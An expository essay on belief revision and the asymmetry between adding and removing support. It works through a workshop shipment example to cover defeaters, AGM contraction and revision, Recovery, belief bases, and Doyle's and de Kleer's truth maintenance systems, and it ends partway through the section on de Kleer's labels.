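# Adding and removing support for a belief: the asymmetry in reasoning systems

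## What it means to add support, withdraw it or defeat it

Belief revision is how a reasoner changes what it accepts when its information changes. It has been a subject of its own since the mid-1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it to the procedures computer scientists wrote for updating databases and to philosophers' attempts, from the 1970s on, to work out when a change of belief is rational.

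Researchers often claim that taking support away from a belief is harder than adding it. A reasoner that gains a supporting fact can often just draw the new conclusion, but one that loses a fact, or meets a reason for doubt, must work out which of its earlier conclusions still stand. Logicians, database researchers and experimental economists have each made a version of this claim, and Dhanda (2026) made it for language models in *DeltaLogic*. Whether the claim is true depends on what "harder" means and on what happens to the support.

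### A shipment and a repair

Suppose a workshop is waiting for a spare part. The manager has a message from the courier reporting delivery and a receipt signed by the storekeeper. Either one alone is enough for her to infer that the part arrived, and she infers from its arrival that the repair can start.

The message and the receipt are her premises, the statements she did not infer. "The shipment arrived" and "the repair can start" are conclusions, which she accepts because of other statements. A support set is a group of premises and rules that is enough to justify a conclusion. The arrival has two support sets. One is the message and the rule that a courier's delivery message normally means delivery. The other is the receipt and a similar rule about signatures. The repair has no evidence of its own, since every reason for starting it depends on the arrival.

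The word "normally" in those rules makes the inferences defeasible, which means they are reasonable on the information at hand but further information can overturn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* contrasts this with deduction, which is monotonic. If a set of premises entails a conclusion, so does every larger set that contains it. A deductive reasoner therefore never loses a conclusion by learning more, but the manager can, even if she keeps every premise she had. The asymmetry therefore concerns support, and the number of statements added or removed is a poor guide to it.

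Four things might happen next, each starting from the message and the receipt.

If the driver phones to confirm the delivery, the belief that it arrived gains a third support set, and nothing the manager already accepts has to change. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, treat a conclusion supported by several arguments as exactly as well justified as the strongest one that survives objection, so on their theory the call need not raise her confidence. That rule is open to dispute, because independent witnesses usually strengthen one another. On any theory, though, the call lets her lose more of her other support and still have a reason to believe the delivery arrived.

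The courier might ask her to disregard the message. This is withdrawal, which many authors call retraction, and it means taking back a premise without asserting that it is false. The receipt is still enough, so she should keep believing that the part arrived and that the repair can start.

The courier might take back the message and the storekeeper the receipt. No support set remains, and she should stop accepting both conclusions.

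Finally, someone might count the stock and find no such part. The result is a defeater, which is information that removes the justification for a conclusion. The manager has gained a premise and lost none, but she may still have to give up her belief that the part arrived.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026) give a compact notation for withdrawals in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*. Let E₀ be the initial evidence, including both facts and rules, and R the part that someone withdraws. The remaining evidence is E₁ = E₀ \ R, and the correct answer is then whatever follows from E₁. A case is answer-preserving if this answer is the same as before and answer-changing if it differs. Withdrawing the courier's message alone is answer-preserving, but withdrawing the receipt as well is answer-changing. The courier's request to disregard the message could have the same wording whether or not a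 receipt exists, so the manager has to check the remaining evidence to know which case she is in.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

The stock count is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that the conclusion itself is false. It opposes the message and the receipt at once, however many documents there are. But it does not automatically outweigh them, because rebuttal is symmetrical, as Pollock and Gillies point out, and the documents are also a reason to doubt the count. The manager may side with the stronger evidence, but if neither side is stronger, she should accept neither "it arrived" nor "it did not arrive". In Pollock and Gillies's own example, one person reports rain and another, equally trusted, denies it. The listener should drop the belief that it is raining but should not conclude that it is dry.

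Now suppose the manager learns that the courier's system sends delivery messages automatically when the van departs. This is an undercutting defeater, which undermines the step from premise to conclusion. The manager did receive a message reporting delivery, but the system would have sent it whether or not the parts arrived. The standard illustration in philosophy is an object that looks red under a red lamp. The lamp is no reason to think the object is some other colour, because red things also look red in red light. Similarly, the automatic message is no reason to think the parts did not arrive, because the system also sends messages at departure for parts that do arrive.

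Undermining attacks a premise. The manager discovers that the message concerned another shipment, so her premise that the courier reported the delivery of *this* part is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* has a similar case, in which Mark thinks his computer has a hardware fault because his wife passed on the opinion of Peter, an expert. It then turns out the opinion came from John, who knows little about computers. Mark has lost his reason for thinking the hardware is faulty, though he hasn't gained any reason to think it is sound.

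The automatic messages and the mix-up over shipments each disable one support set but don't affect the receipt, so the arrival is still supported in both cases. The stock count casts doubt directly on the arrival. News that casts doubt on something, like news that a premise has gone, therefore doesn't settle by itself whether to keep the conclusion. The manager must find out what the doubt applies to and what else supports the conclusion.

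Strength also matters, but the theories disagree about how. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken let a rebutting or undermining attack succeed only if its target is not stronger than the attacker, while an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of strength. Pollock and Gillies require every defeater, including undercutters, to be at least as well justified as the weakest element of the inference it attacks. A vague rumour that the messages are automatic might therefore be too weak to stop the courier's message from counting as support on Pollock and Gillies's account, but it would do so in ASPIC+, provided that the argument from the rumour itself stands.

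One can also redescribe undercutting as undermining. If the manager writes down "the courier's messages go out on delivery" as a premise, then the news about automatic messages contradicts that premise. Modgil and Prakken resist this move, partly because some logicians find that such translations give counterintuitive results, and partly because people do jump to conclusions that their grounds do not guarantee. The choice makes little difference in the shipment case, because the news does not challenge the receipt under either description.

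### Reinstatement

A defeater can itself be defeated. Suppose the count found nothing and the manager stopped believing that the part had arrived, but she then hears that the counters had searched the wrong storeroom. This undercuts the count. She is again entitled to believe that the part arrived, based on the same message and receipt, without any new evidence of delivery. The return of a conclusion when its defeater is defeated is called reinstatement. The manager can still believe that the count found nothing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a defeater can lose its force while the statement that expresses it remains credible.

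Modgil and Prakken give the rule behind this, which comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. An argument X is acceptable relative to a set S of arguments if, for every argument that defeats X, some member of S defeats that argument in turn. A cautious reasoner can apply the rule in rounds:

1. Accept every argument that has no defeater. Here that is the argument from the wrong storeroom.
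2. Accept every argument whose defeaters all fall to arguments already in the accepted set. The only defeater of the arguments from the message and the receipt is the count, and the storeroom argument defeats the count. Both come back, and the argument for starting the repair comes back with them.
3. Stop when a round adds nothing.

The procedure is mechanical enough to be used for grading. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses such a program to compute which claims in an artificial dispute stand, then scores language models against the result.

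Reinstatement also requires memory. If the manager had thrown away the message and the receipt when the count came in, the news about the storeroom could not have restored the support they gave. For this kind of reason, Pollock and Gillies argue that a description of a reasoner must include its arguments as well as its current beliefs, even arguments that are currently defeated.

### Taking back and denying

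Ordinary speech blurs two distinctions that matter here. The first is between withdrawing a premise and asserting its negation. According to Park and colleagues, withdrawing Q removes the assertion of Q without adding not-Q, whereas adding not-Q while keeping Q produces a contradiction.

The same holds for conclusions. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, calls a sentence accepted if it is among the reasoner's beliefs and rejected if its negation is. Many sentences are neither. When the manager loses both documents, she should stop accepting "the shipment arrived" but not reject it, because losing the documents is not evidence that the shipment did not arrive.

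Pollock and Gillies observe that an argument for not-P can undercut arguments that never depended on P. Good evidence that the part never came would suggest that the storekeeper signs for things he has not received, and the manager would then have to doubt every other delivery for which his signature is her evidence. Merely losing her grounds for believing that this part arrived would not give her that reason to doubt the others.

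### Two opposite errors

Inertia is the error of keeping an answer that the evidence no longer justifies, as when the manager still sends the mechanic in after both documents have gone. Over-retraction is the opposite error of dropping an answer that the remaining evidence still justifies, as when the courier takes back the message and she cancels the repair despite having a valid receipt on her desk.

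Two crude habits show why a study has to measure both errors. One reasoner always repeats its earlier answer, and another switches to "cannot tell" whenever any news comes in. In the table, the stock count and the documents are assumed to be equally reliable.

| Event | Correct answer to "Did the shipment arrive?" | Always repeat | Always change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver confirms delivery | Yes | Correct | Over-retraction |
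| The courier withdraws the message | Yes | Correct | Over-retraction |
| Both documents are gone | Cannot tell | Inertia | Correct |
| The stock count finds nothing | Cannot tell | Inertia | Correct |

Neither habit involves thinking about the evidence, and each scores two out of four. The reasoner that always changes its answer would get a perfect score on a test made up only of cases where the answer should change. Park and colleagues also conclude that neither repeating an earlier answer nor rejecting it shows, by itself, that anyone has reassessed anything. Dhanda likewise reports separate rates for outdated answers that a model keeps and sound answers that it changes.

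### Three meanings of "harder"

The claim that removal is harder than addition runs together three claims, about logic, about computation and about performance.

On the logical reading, logic determines the result of adding a sentence but not of giving up a *conclusion*. If K is everything a reasoner accepts, then adding a sentence p gives K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), where Cn stands for "all the logical consequences of". Gärdenfors shows that no purely logical definition determines a single result for removal. Suppose that the manager must stop accepting "the repair can start" while she accepts both "the part arrived" and "if the part arrived, the repair can start". She has to give up one of the two, and logic does not determine which. When the courier withdraws a *premise* instead, logic again determines the result, which is whatever follows from the premises that remain.

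In computational terms, removing support takes more work than adding it. The evidence comes largely from databases that store facts together with everything that can be derived from them by rules, often written in the language Datalog. According to *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017), standard methods handle insertion well, but deletion is "much more involved", because the program must check whether each affected fact, perhaps among millions, can still be derived another way. The extra work is not inevitable. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) describes deletion as often much slower than addition, but also points to the extreme case of deleting every fact. Starting afresh then takes no work, while the usual deletion algorithm processes the facts one at a time.

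On the performance reading, reasoners are worse at removing support for a belief than at adding it. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026) found that people change their beliefs less after a retraction than after new information of equal weight, and respond more slowly and less accurately to the retraction.

One of these claims can be true when another is false, so evidence for one reading is not yet evidence for another. A database program may take a long time to process a deletion and still end up with exactly the right facts. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would still face the manager's choice between the arrival and the rule. Withdrawing the courier's message is trivial on two of the readings, since there is one correct outcome and one document to check, but a person or a machine could still get it wrong.

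### How a language model meets a withdrawal

Much of the recent evidence on performance concerns language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. A model answers from its context, the input text that contains instructions, evidence and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. In their experiments, Park and colleagues withdraw a premise by adding a later instruction to disregard it, so the premise and the answer the model built on it both stay in the context. A logic program would delete the premise and derive everything again.

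Chain-of-thought is the practice of having a model write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The written steps become part of the context, so the model can use them when it produces the answer. They may be long or as short as a single brief reason.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a specific task, such as withdrawals of support paired with the correct answers. It changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds to any text. This change affects every later conversation, whereas an instruction in the context affects only the conversation that contains it.

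## Logic: why adding a premise has one result and giving up a conclusion has several

The operator Cn, which turns a set of sentences into the set of all its logical consequences, satisfies three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- Inclusion: A ⊆ Cn(A). Every premise is one of its own consequences.
- Monotony: if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). A larger set of premises has at least the consequences of a smaller one.
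- Iteration: Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A)). Drawing further consequences from the consequences yields nothing new.

A deductive reasoner never loses a conclusion by adding a premise p to its premises A. Because A is part of A ∪ {p}, whatever follows from A also follows from A ∪ {p}, a property called monotony. This holds even if p contradicts A. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner then concludes every sentence, including everything it concluded before.

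The same condition applies to deletion. A without p is a subset of A, so deleting a premise never produces a new conclusion. The reasoner may lose some conclusions, or none if the remaining premises still imply them all. Each operation has exactly one result, Cn(A ∪ {p}) for addition and Cn(A \ {p}) for deletion.

### Default rules

This account depends on rules without exceptions. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, used birds to show the problem that exceptions cause. "All birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict one another as soon as there is a penguin. One can instead write "every bird that is not a penguin, not an ostrich and so on flies". But then a reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot conclude that she flies, because it would first have to prove that she is none of the exceptions.

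Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) developed a logic for such cases. A default rule has the form (a : b) / c. If the reasoner accepts a, and b is consistent with everything it accepts, it may infer c. The rule for birds is

(x is a bird : x flies) / x flies.

Suppose the premises are that Tweety is a bird, that every penguin is a bird and that no penguin flies. Tweety meets the first condition of the rule. Nothing implies that she doesn't fly, so she meets the second as well, and the reasoner concludes that she flies.

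The reasoner then adds the premise that Tweety is a penguin. She is still a bird, but "Tweety does not fly" now follows by ordinary deduction, so the second condition fails. The reasoner has to give up "Tweety flies", although it has kept all its earlier premises. If it later withdraws the new premise, the rule applies again and "Tweety flies" comes back. Removing a premise has then added a conclusion, which is impossible in classical logic.

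Databases behave this way too. If an airline's schedule lists no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, a traveller concludes that there isn't one. Adding the flight to the schedule removes that conclusion, and deleting the entry restores it. The traveller is assuming that anything unlisted is false, which Reiter calls the closed world assumption. He points out that it presumes complete knowledge of the subject. Withdrawing a statement amounts to denying it only where this assumption holds.

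With default rules, adding a premise can also have several results. Reiter defines an extension as a set of conclusions that the rules permit a reasoner to hold together. A rule applies only if what it assumes is consistent with the whole extension, including conclusions that other rules have yet to supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that a reasoner therefore has to guess an extension and then check it. There may be one, several or none. In the standard example, Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. A reasoner who knows only that Nixon is a Quaker has one extension, in which he is a pacifist. If the reasoner learns that he is also a Republican, there are two extensions, and the rules do not favour either.

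A sceptical reasoner accepts only what every extension contains. This makes the result unique again, but the reasoner may have to give up one conclusion after adding another as a premise. Suppose one rule allows a reasoner to assume a if nothing contradicts it, and a second allows anyone who accepts "a or b" to assume not-a if nothing contradicts that. At first there is one extension, because the reasoner can only reach "a or b" by inferring a, which blocks the second rule. If the reasoner then adds "a or b" as a premise, the second rule can apply without the first, and a second extension appears in which a is false. The sceptical reasoner must now give up a, because only one of the two extensions contains it.

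A reasoner can even drop a conclusion when its premises stay the same. After inferring something by default, it may find that another inference from information it already had conflicts with the first.

The important distinction is therefore between gaining conclusions and losing them. It matches the distinction between adding and deleting premises only if the logic is monotonic.

### Expansion and contraction

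The dominant theory of belief change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM represents what a reasoner accepts as a belief set, a set K that contains all its own logical consequences, written K = Cn(K). Nobody has all the consequences of their beliefs in mind, but the philosopher Isaac Levi replies that a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, which is more than she actually believes.

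Expansion is the operation K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}) from the previous section. Its result is the smallest closed set that contains K and p. There is always a smallest one, because the sentences common to all closed sets containing K and p also form a closed set containing K and p.

Contraction, written K ÷ q, removes q. It is less simple than adding a premise because K often has no largest closed part that lacks q. For example, the manager in the previous section has to give up q, "the repair can start", but she also accepts p, "the part arrived", and p → q. She can keep either p or p → q, but not both.

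AGM calls the maximal parts of a set A that do not imply q its remainders, and writes A ⊥ q for the set of them. For the two-sentence set {p, p → q} the remainders are {p} and {p → q}. A selection function γ picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the result is whatever the selected ones have in common:

K ÷ q = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ q).

This is called partial meet contraction. The manager keeps as much as possible if γ selects a single remainder, and only what all the remainders share if γ selects all of them. The table gives the possible results, first for the two sentences alone and then for the belief set that contains all their consequences.

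| Remainders selected | From {p, p → q} | From Cn({p, p → q}) |
|---|---|---|
| The one that keeps p | {p} | Cn({p}) |
| The one that keeps p → q | {p → q} | Cn({p ↔ q}) |
| Both | Nothing | Cn({q → p}) |

The last column contains more because a belief set includes the consequences of p. One of these is q → p, "if the repair can start, the part arrived", which is true in classical logic whenever p is. Keeping it never makes q derivable again, so every remainder includes it.

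The same choice is easier to see in terms of possible situations. Either the part arrived or it didn't, and either the repair can start or it can't, which makes four situations. The manager's beliefs rule out all but the one in which the part arrived and the repair can start. Expansion rules out every situation in which the new sentence is false, so it has only one result. To give up q, she has to readmit at least one situation in which the repair can't start. There are two, one in which the part arrived and one in which it didn't. Readmitting the first, the second or both gives the three belief sets in the last column. Her belief set records which situations she has ruled out, but not which of them is more likely if she was wrong.

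AGM's six basic postulates do not settle her choice. The result must be closed, lack q (unless q is a logical truth) and contain nothing new. Nothing may change if she didn't accept q to begin with, and logically equivalent sentences must be treated the same way. The sixth postulate, Recovery, is discussed below. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies all six if and only if it is a partial meet contraction, so all three belief sets in the table comply. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, makes the corresponding point that AGM's postulates for revision define a range of rational results, and something outside logic has to select one.

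### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposes choosing which beliefs to give up by their epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A reasoner forced to give something up should start with the lowest-ranked beliefs. This generally favours keeping natural laws over single facts, because laws explain more.

If one sentence implies another, the implied sentence must rank at least as high, because the reasoner cannot give it up and keep the sentence that implies it. A conjunction ranks exactly as high as its lower-ranked part. When the reasoner gives up a sentence q that is not a logical truth, it keeps another belief s if and only if "q or s" ranks strictly above q.

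In the manager's case, her belief that the part arrived survives if "p or q" ranks above q. Her rule survives if p → q ranks above q, since "q or (p → q)" is equivalent to p → q. The belief and the rule can't both survive, because the conjunction of "p or q" with p → q is equivalent to q, so q ranks exactly as high as the lower of the two. If "p or q" is lower, she gives up her belief that the part arrived. If p → q is lower, she gives up the rule. If they tie, she gives up both. A given ranking therefore produces a single result, but another ranking can produce a different one.

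This turns the problem of choosing into one of ranking. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory requires such orderings but gives limited guidance on how to obtain them from users, data or experts. They also adapt an example in which the advice about laws and facts doesn't help. John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. It seems to follow that Massaguassú is in Portugal, but it is in Brazil. None of the three statements is a law, and giving up any one of them would remove the conflict.

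### Revision

Revision, written K * p, adds a sentence and keeps the result consistent. AGM builds it from the other two operations by the Levi identity:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To revise its beliefs with a new sentence, the reasoner first gives up the sentence's negation and then adds the sentence. If it didn't accept the negation, the first step changes nothing and revision is the same as expansion. Revision therefore has one result unless the new sentence conflicts with what the reasoner already accepts, in which case it has as many results as giving up the negation does.

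Suppose the manager learns that the repair cannot start. She must give up q and then add ¬q. If she kept p in the first step, she now believes that the part arrived and that her rule was wrong. If she kept the rule, she infers that the part did not arrive. If she kept neither, she has no opinion about the arrival. The news is the same in each case and adding ¬q involves no choice, so the different results come from what she gave up in the first step.

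For belief sets, the order of the steps matters. If the manager added ¬q first, her beliefs would contradict one another, and her closed belief set would contain every sentence in the language. Every inconsistent belief set is that same set, so she could not tell from it what she had believed before.

### A door that might be open

A theorem from 2026 concerns dynamic epistemic logic, a different formalism that represents how announcements and other events change what people believe. In its standard form, an event eliminates possibilities. This suits expansion, but contraction requires restoring possibilities.

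*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) starts with an example in which Alice believes that she locked her office door, and Bob, whom she trusts, tells her that it was open. The standard update eliminates every possibility in which the door is closed. Those were the only possibilities Alice considered, so none remain, and the logic represents her as believing contradictions.

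The usual repair is to rank possibilities by plausibility and say that Alice believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones. A plausibility event model represents the announcement and ranks the events that might be taking place. The update pairs each possibility with each event that could occur in it. It ranks the pairs by event first, and uses Alice's old ranking of possibilities only to break ties. When Bob says that the door was open, the event ranking makes the open door most plausible, so Alice changes her mind.

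In the case relevant to contraction, Bob says only that the door *might* be open. Alice should then suspend judgement and treat "open" and "closed" as equally plausible. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no plausibility event model produces this result.

The obstacle is that pairs are ranked by their events first, and by Alice's old ranking of the possibilities only when the events tie. Two pairs therefore tie only if their events tie and their possibilities tied beforehand. Alice began by ranking "closed" strictly above "open", so a "closed" pair can never tie with an "open" one. The door is therefore in the same state in all the most plausible pairs, which means the update can reverse her belief but can't leave her undecided.

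The theorem limits one widely used method of updating but does not show that contraction is incoherent. An AGM contraction easily handles Alice's case by readmitting the most plausible situations in which the door is open. Belardinelli and Zhang also define an operation that does not use plausibility rankings. When an agent hears that a statement might be false, she starts to consider every possibility in which it is false, unless she did not believe the statement to begin with, in which case nothing changes.

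That operation has a single result because it readmits every open-door possibility, which in AGM terms corresponds to selecting all the remainders. But it can also remove beliefs that have nothing to do with the door. If Alice also believes that her office light is off, then on hearing that the door might be open, she must consider the possibility that the door is open and the light is on, provided the model contains it. She then stops believing that the light is off, although Bob said nothing about the light. To keep that belief, she would need some ranking of the open-door possibilities, which, again, logic alone does not supply.

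Belardinelli and Zhang's logic also covers beliefs about one's own beliefs, and this breaks the AGM rule that contraction adds no new beliefs. When Alice gives up her belief that the door is closed, she comes to believe that she doesn't believe it. The rule still holds for beliefs about plain facts, such as whether the door is closed.

### Recovery and the Cleopatra novel

If a reasoner gives up p and then accepts it again, does it return to where it started? The Recovery postulate requires at least that every old belief come back:

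K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Recovery is the most disputed postulate in the theory, although it sounds right for someone who loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket. Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision, gives this counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells him that the book is a historical novel, and he gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. He should accept that, but Recovery also requires him to believe again in both the son and the daughter, and he has no reason to believe in either.

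The trouble comes from the conditionals that contraction keeps. Adding p can restore a belief s only if the reduced set still contains "if p, then s". So under Recovery, the reader must still believe "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", even though the novel was his only reason to believe it. In the workshop example, the conditional q → p has the same role, and it remained in every belief set in the table.

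A contraction takes as input the sentence to remove, but not the reason for removing it. The friend's news destroyed the reader's evidence for everything he had taken from the book. In AGM, however, the input is only the sentence "Cleopatra had a child", and the reader keeps whatever he doesn't strictly have to drop to stop accepting that sentence.

In another of the entry's examples, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and hence a criminal. When she gives up the belief that he is a criminal, she must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. She then learns that he is a shoplifter, which implies that he is a criminal, and under Recovery she must believe again that he is a mass murderer.

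Recovery has proved difficult to replace. One candidate postulate lets a reasoner drop a belief only if that belief helps to imply the sentence being given up. For belief sets, this postulate implies Recovery, although it looks weaker. The belief "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" never helps to prove that she had a child, so the reader again has to keep it.

Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied a more drastic operation, severe withdrawal, which avoids Recovery by dropping every belief that does not rank above the sentence being given up. Someone who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. But under severe withdrawal, for at least one of the two beliefs, giving it up means giving up the other as well. According to the entry, the search for a plausible contraction of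 belief sets without Recovery is still open.

In *A Generalisation of AGM Contraction and Revision to Fragments of First-Order Logic*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues define a contraction for weaker logics, whose languages may lack "or" and "not". It satisfies all the AGM postulates for contraction except Recovery, which they call controversial.

### Belief bases

A different response is to separate the beliefs that a reasoner holds independently from the beliefs it derives from them. The independent beliefs form the belief base. Changes apply to the base, and a derived belief disappears when the base no longer implies it.

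Suppose the reader's base contains only "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". Each implies that she had a child, so to give up that conclusion he must give up both. He also loses the conditional "if she had a child, she had a son", because it was never in the base. When he later adds "Cleopatra had a child", he gets that sentence and its consequences but neither of the old beliefs. The same method does restore the belief about the dollar, because there the sentence he adds back is the one he gave up.

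The base therefore contains information that the belief set lacks. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob holds the first and infers the second from it, because he also believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Their belief sets are identical. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

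AGM can reproduce this difference by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions, but a base also records why they differ. Theorists have often associated bases with foundationalist theories of justification and belief sets with coherentist ones, though Hansson's entry rejects that equation.

Starting from a base still leaves a choice of what to give up, as the several entries in the table's left-hand result column show. A base A does make it possible to withdraw a named premise b, with the single result Cn(A \ {b}). Withdrawing b differs from ceasing to accept it, because the rest of the base may still imply b. In that case b remains accepted as a derived belief, and ceasing to accept it requires further deletions.

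The shipment shows how far apart the two instructions can be. Ignore exceptions for the moment, so that classical logic applies, and give the manager a base of five sentences:

- the courier's message reports delivery;
- if the message reports delivery, the part arrived;
- the storekeeper signed the receipt;
- if he signed, the part arrived;
- if the part arrived, the repair can start.

If the courier withdraws the message, she deletes the first sentence. The other four still imply that the part arrived and that the repair can start. She does not need to rank her beliefs.

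Now suppose someone tells her to stop believing that the part arrived. Logicians call a minimal set that implies a sentence a kernel for that sentence. It is the deductive version of a minimal support set. This belief has two kernels, the message with its rule and the receipt with its rule. Kernel contraction removes at least one member of each. Even if she removes only one from each, she can do this in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. A third independent document with its own rule would raise the number to eight. Extra support protects the belief when she loses a single premise, but it also gives her more ways to give the belief up.

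There are five minimal ways to give up "the repair can start." She can delete the rule that connects the arrival to the repair, or break the support for the arrival in any of the four ways above. If her policy were to delete as few sentences as possible, she would delete the connecting rule, since that takes only one deletion. This would be the wrong choice if the repair can't start because the part never came.

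Gaining a conclusion can involve a choice too, if the reasoner has to find grounds for it. Someone who wants to establish that the part arrived could look for a message, a receipt or a witness. Expansion avoids that choice because it adds the new sentence to the belief set without requiring grounds. Contraction can't just delete the one sentence, because it would still follow from the sentences that imply it.

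## Algorithms: what a program must record to withdraw a premise

A program can always withdraw a premise from a belief base correctly by deleting it, discarding every derived conclusion and deriving conclusions again from the premises that remain. It can handle a new premise the same way. If the rules have no exceptions, withdrawal takes, if anything, less computation than addition, because fewer premises never yield more conclusions.

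Recomputation relies on the same premises always yielding the same conclusions. Rule engines meet this condition, but a program that uses a language model to draw conclusions may not, as Choudhary (2026) found in *Keep Your Receipts*.

The drawback is wasted work, since changing one fact among millions usually leaves most conclusions unchanged. Databases therefore often store their conclusions and update only those affected by a change. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, describe the idea that this saves work as a rule of thumb that can fail, for example when someone deletes a whole table. The difference in work between adding and withdrawing a premise arises only in these incremental programs, which reuse earlier results.

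Suppose a delivery log has three entries, two for Hill's Couriers and one for Marsh, and a program keeps a list of the couriers that have delivered something. When a new entry comes in, the program adds the courier unless it is already on the list. If someone deletes the Marsh entry, the program must remove Marsh from the list, but if someone deletes one of the Hill entries, it must keep Hill. The program can't tell which to do from the list alone, because the list doesn't record how many entries each courier has.

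José Blakeley, Per-Åke Larson and Frank Tompa use an example of this form in a chapter of Gupta and Mumick's collection *Materialized Views*, and give two remedies. The program can store a count beside each name, or it can keep the delivery number in the list so that every line comes from exactly one entry. Either way, when the program draws a conclusion, it has to record information that it will need only if a premise is withdrawn.

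### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system records the reasons for each conclusion. It has a node for every statement and a list of justifications. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes each justification as (I, O, c), which means that the program must accept the statement c if it accepts everything on the IN-list I and nothing on the OUT-list O. The program marks each accepted node IN and every other node OUT. OUT does not mean that a statement is false, because the statement's negation would have its own node.

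The shipment from the earlier sections needs five justifications:

- (∅, ∅, message), which makes the courier's message a premise;
- (∅, ∅, receipt), which does the same for the receipt;
- ({message}, {automatic}, arrived), where "automatic" stands for "the courier's system sends messages at departure";
- ({receipt}, {careless}, arrived), where "careless" stands for "the storekeeper signs for things he has not received";
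- ({arrived}, ∅, repair).

Nothing justifies "automatic" or "careless", so both are OUT and the other four nodes are IN. Every IN node must also have a non-circular chain of valid justifications.

If a node has several valid justifications, the program picks one as its current support. Suppose it has picked the message as the support for the arrival, and the courier then withdraws the message. The program relabels the nodes as follows:

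1. It deletes (∅, ∅, message). The message has no other justification, so its node goes OUT.
2. It follows current supports forward from the message, which leads to the arrival and then to the repair. It clears both marks, because both nodes may have lost their support.
3. It looks for another valid justification for each cleared node, using only nodes whose marks are settled. The receipt justifies the arrival, which goes back IN, and the arrival then justifies the repair.
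4. It marks OUT any cleared node for which it has found nothing. Here there are none.

If the program had picked the receipt as the arrival's current support, it would have stopped after the first step. The same withdrawal can therefore take more or less work depending on an arbitrary earlier choice.

An undercutting defeater triggers the same procedure. If the manager learns that the messages are automatic, she adds that as a premise, its node goes IN, and the justification from the message stops being valid. The program keeps the invalid justification, which becomes valid again if she later withdraws the premise, so reinstatement needs no extra mechanism.

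A second procedure, dependency-directed backtracking, resolves conflicts. Suppose a stock count does not find the part. The manager adds ({count}, {miscounted}, absent), which lets her infer that the part is absent unless someone miscounted, and ({arrived, absent}, ∅, contradiction). When the contradiction node goes IN, the program traces its support back to the conclusions that depend on something being OUT, here "arrived" and "absent". It picks one and defeats it by adding a justification for a node on its OUT-list.

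If the program picks "absent", it brings "miscounted" IN, which resolves the conflict. If it picks "arrived", it brings "automatic" IN, but it then supports the arrival with the receipt instead and the contradiction returns, so it has to backtrack again and defeat the receipt too. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, complains of such sequences, in which resolving one contradiction produces others and a node may change its mark many times before the program settles.

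Doyle's backtracking never removes a premise, so the program leaves a contradiction in place if it does not depend on any defeasible step. The procedure also has to choose between conflicting pieces of evidence. If the count and the documents are equally reliable, the manager should suspend judgement about the arrival, but the program concludes either that the count was wrong or that both documents were misleading.

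The record of dependencies also saves work in searches. In one of de Kleer's puzzles, a program chooses 0 or 1 for each of x, y and z, runs a slow calculation on each choice, and requires the result for y to differ from the results for x and z. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 slow calculations. Undoing the most recent choice after each failure takes 14, but sometimes changes z when x and y alone caused the failure. De Kleer counts eight of the 14 as easily avoidable, which leaves six, one for each value of each variable.

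### De Kleer's labels

Doyle's marks describe what follows from one set of premises at a time. De Kleer replaced them with labels. A label lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which a statement follows, where an assumption is anything the program may later withdraw. The label is in effect a list of support sets, traced back to the assumptions.

Let M be the message, R the receipt and K the assumption that the mechanic is free, and suppose the repair needs both the part and the mechanic. The labels are:

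- arrived: {M}, {R}
- repair: {M, K}, {R, K}

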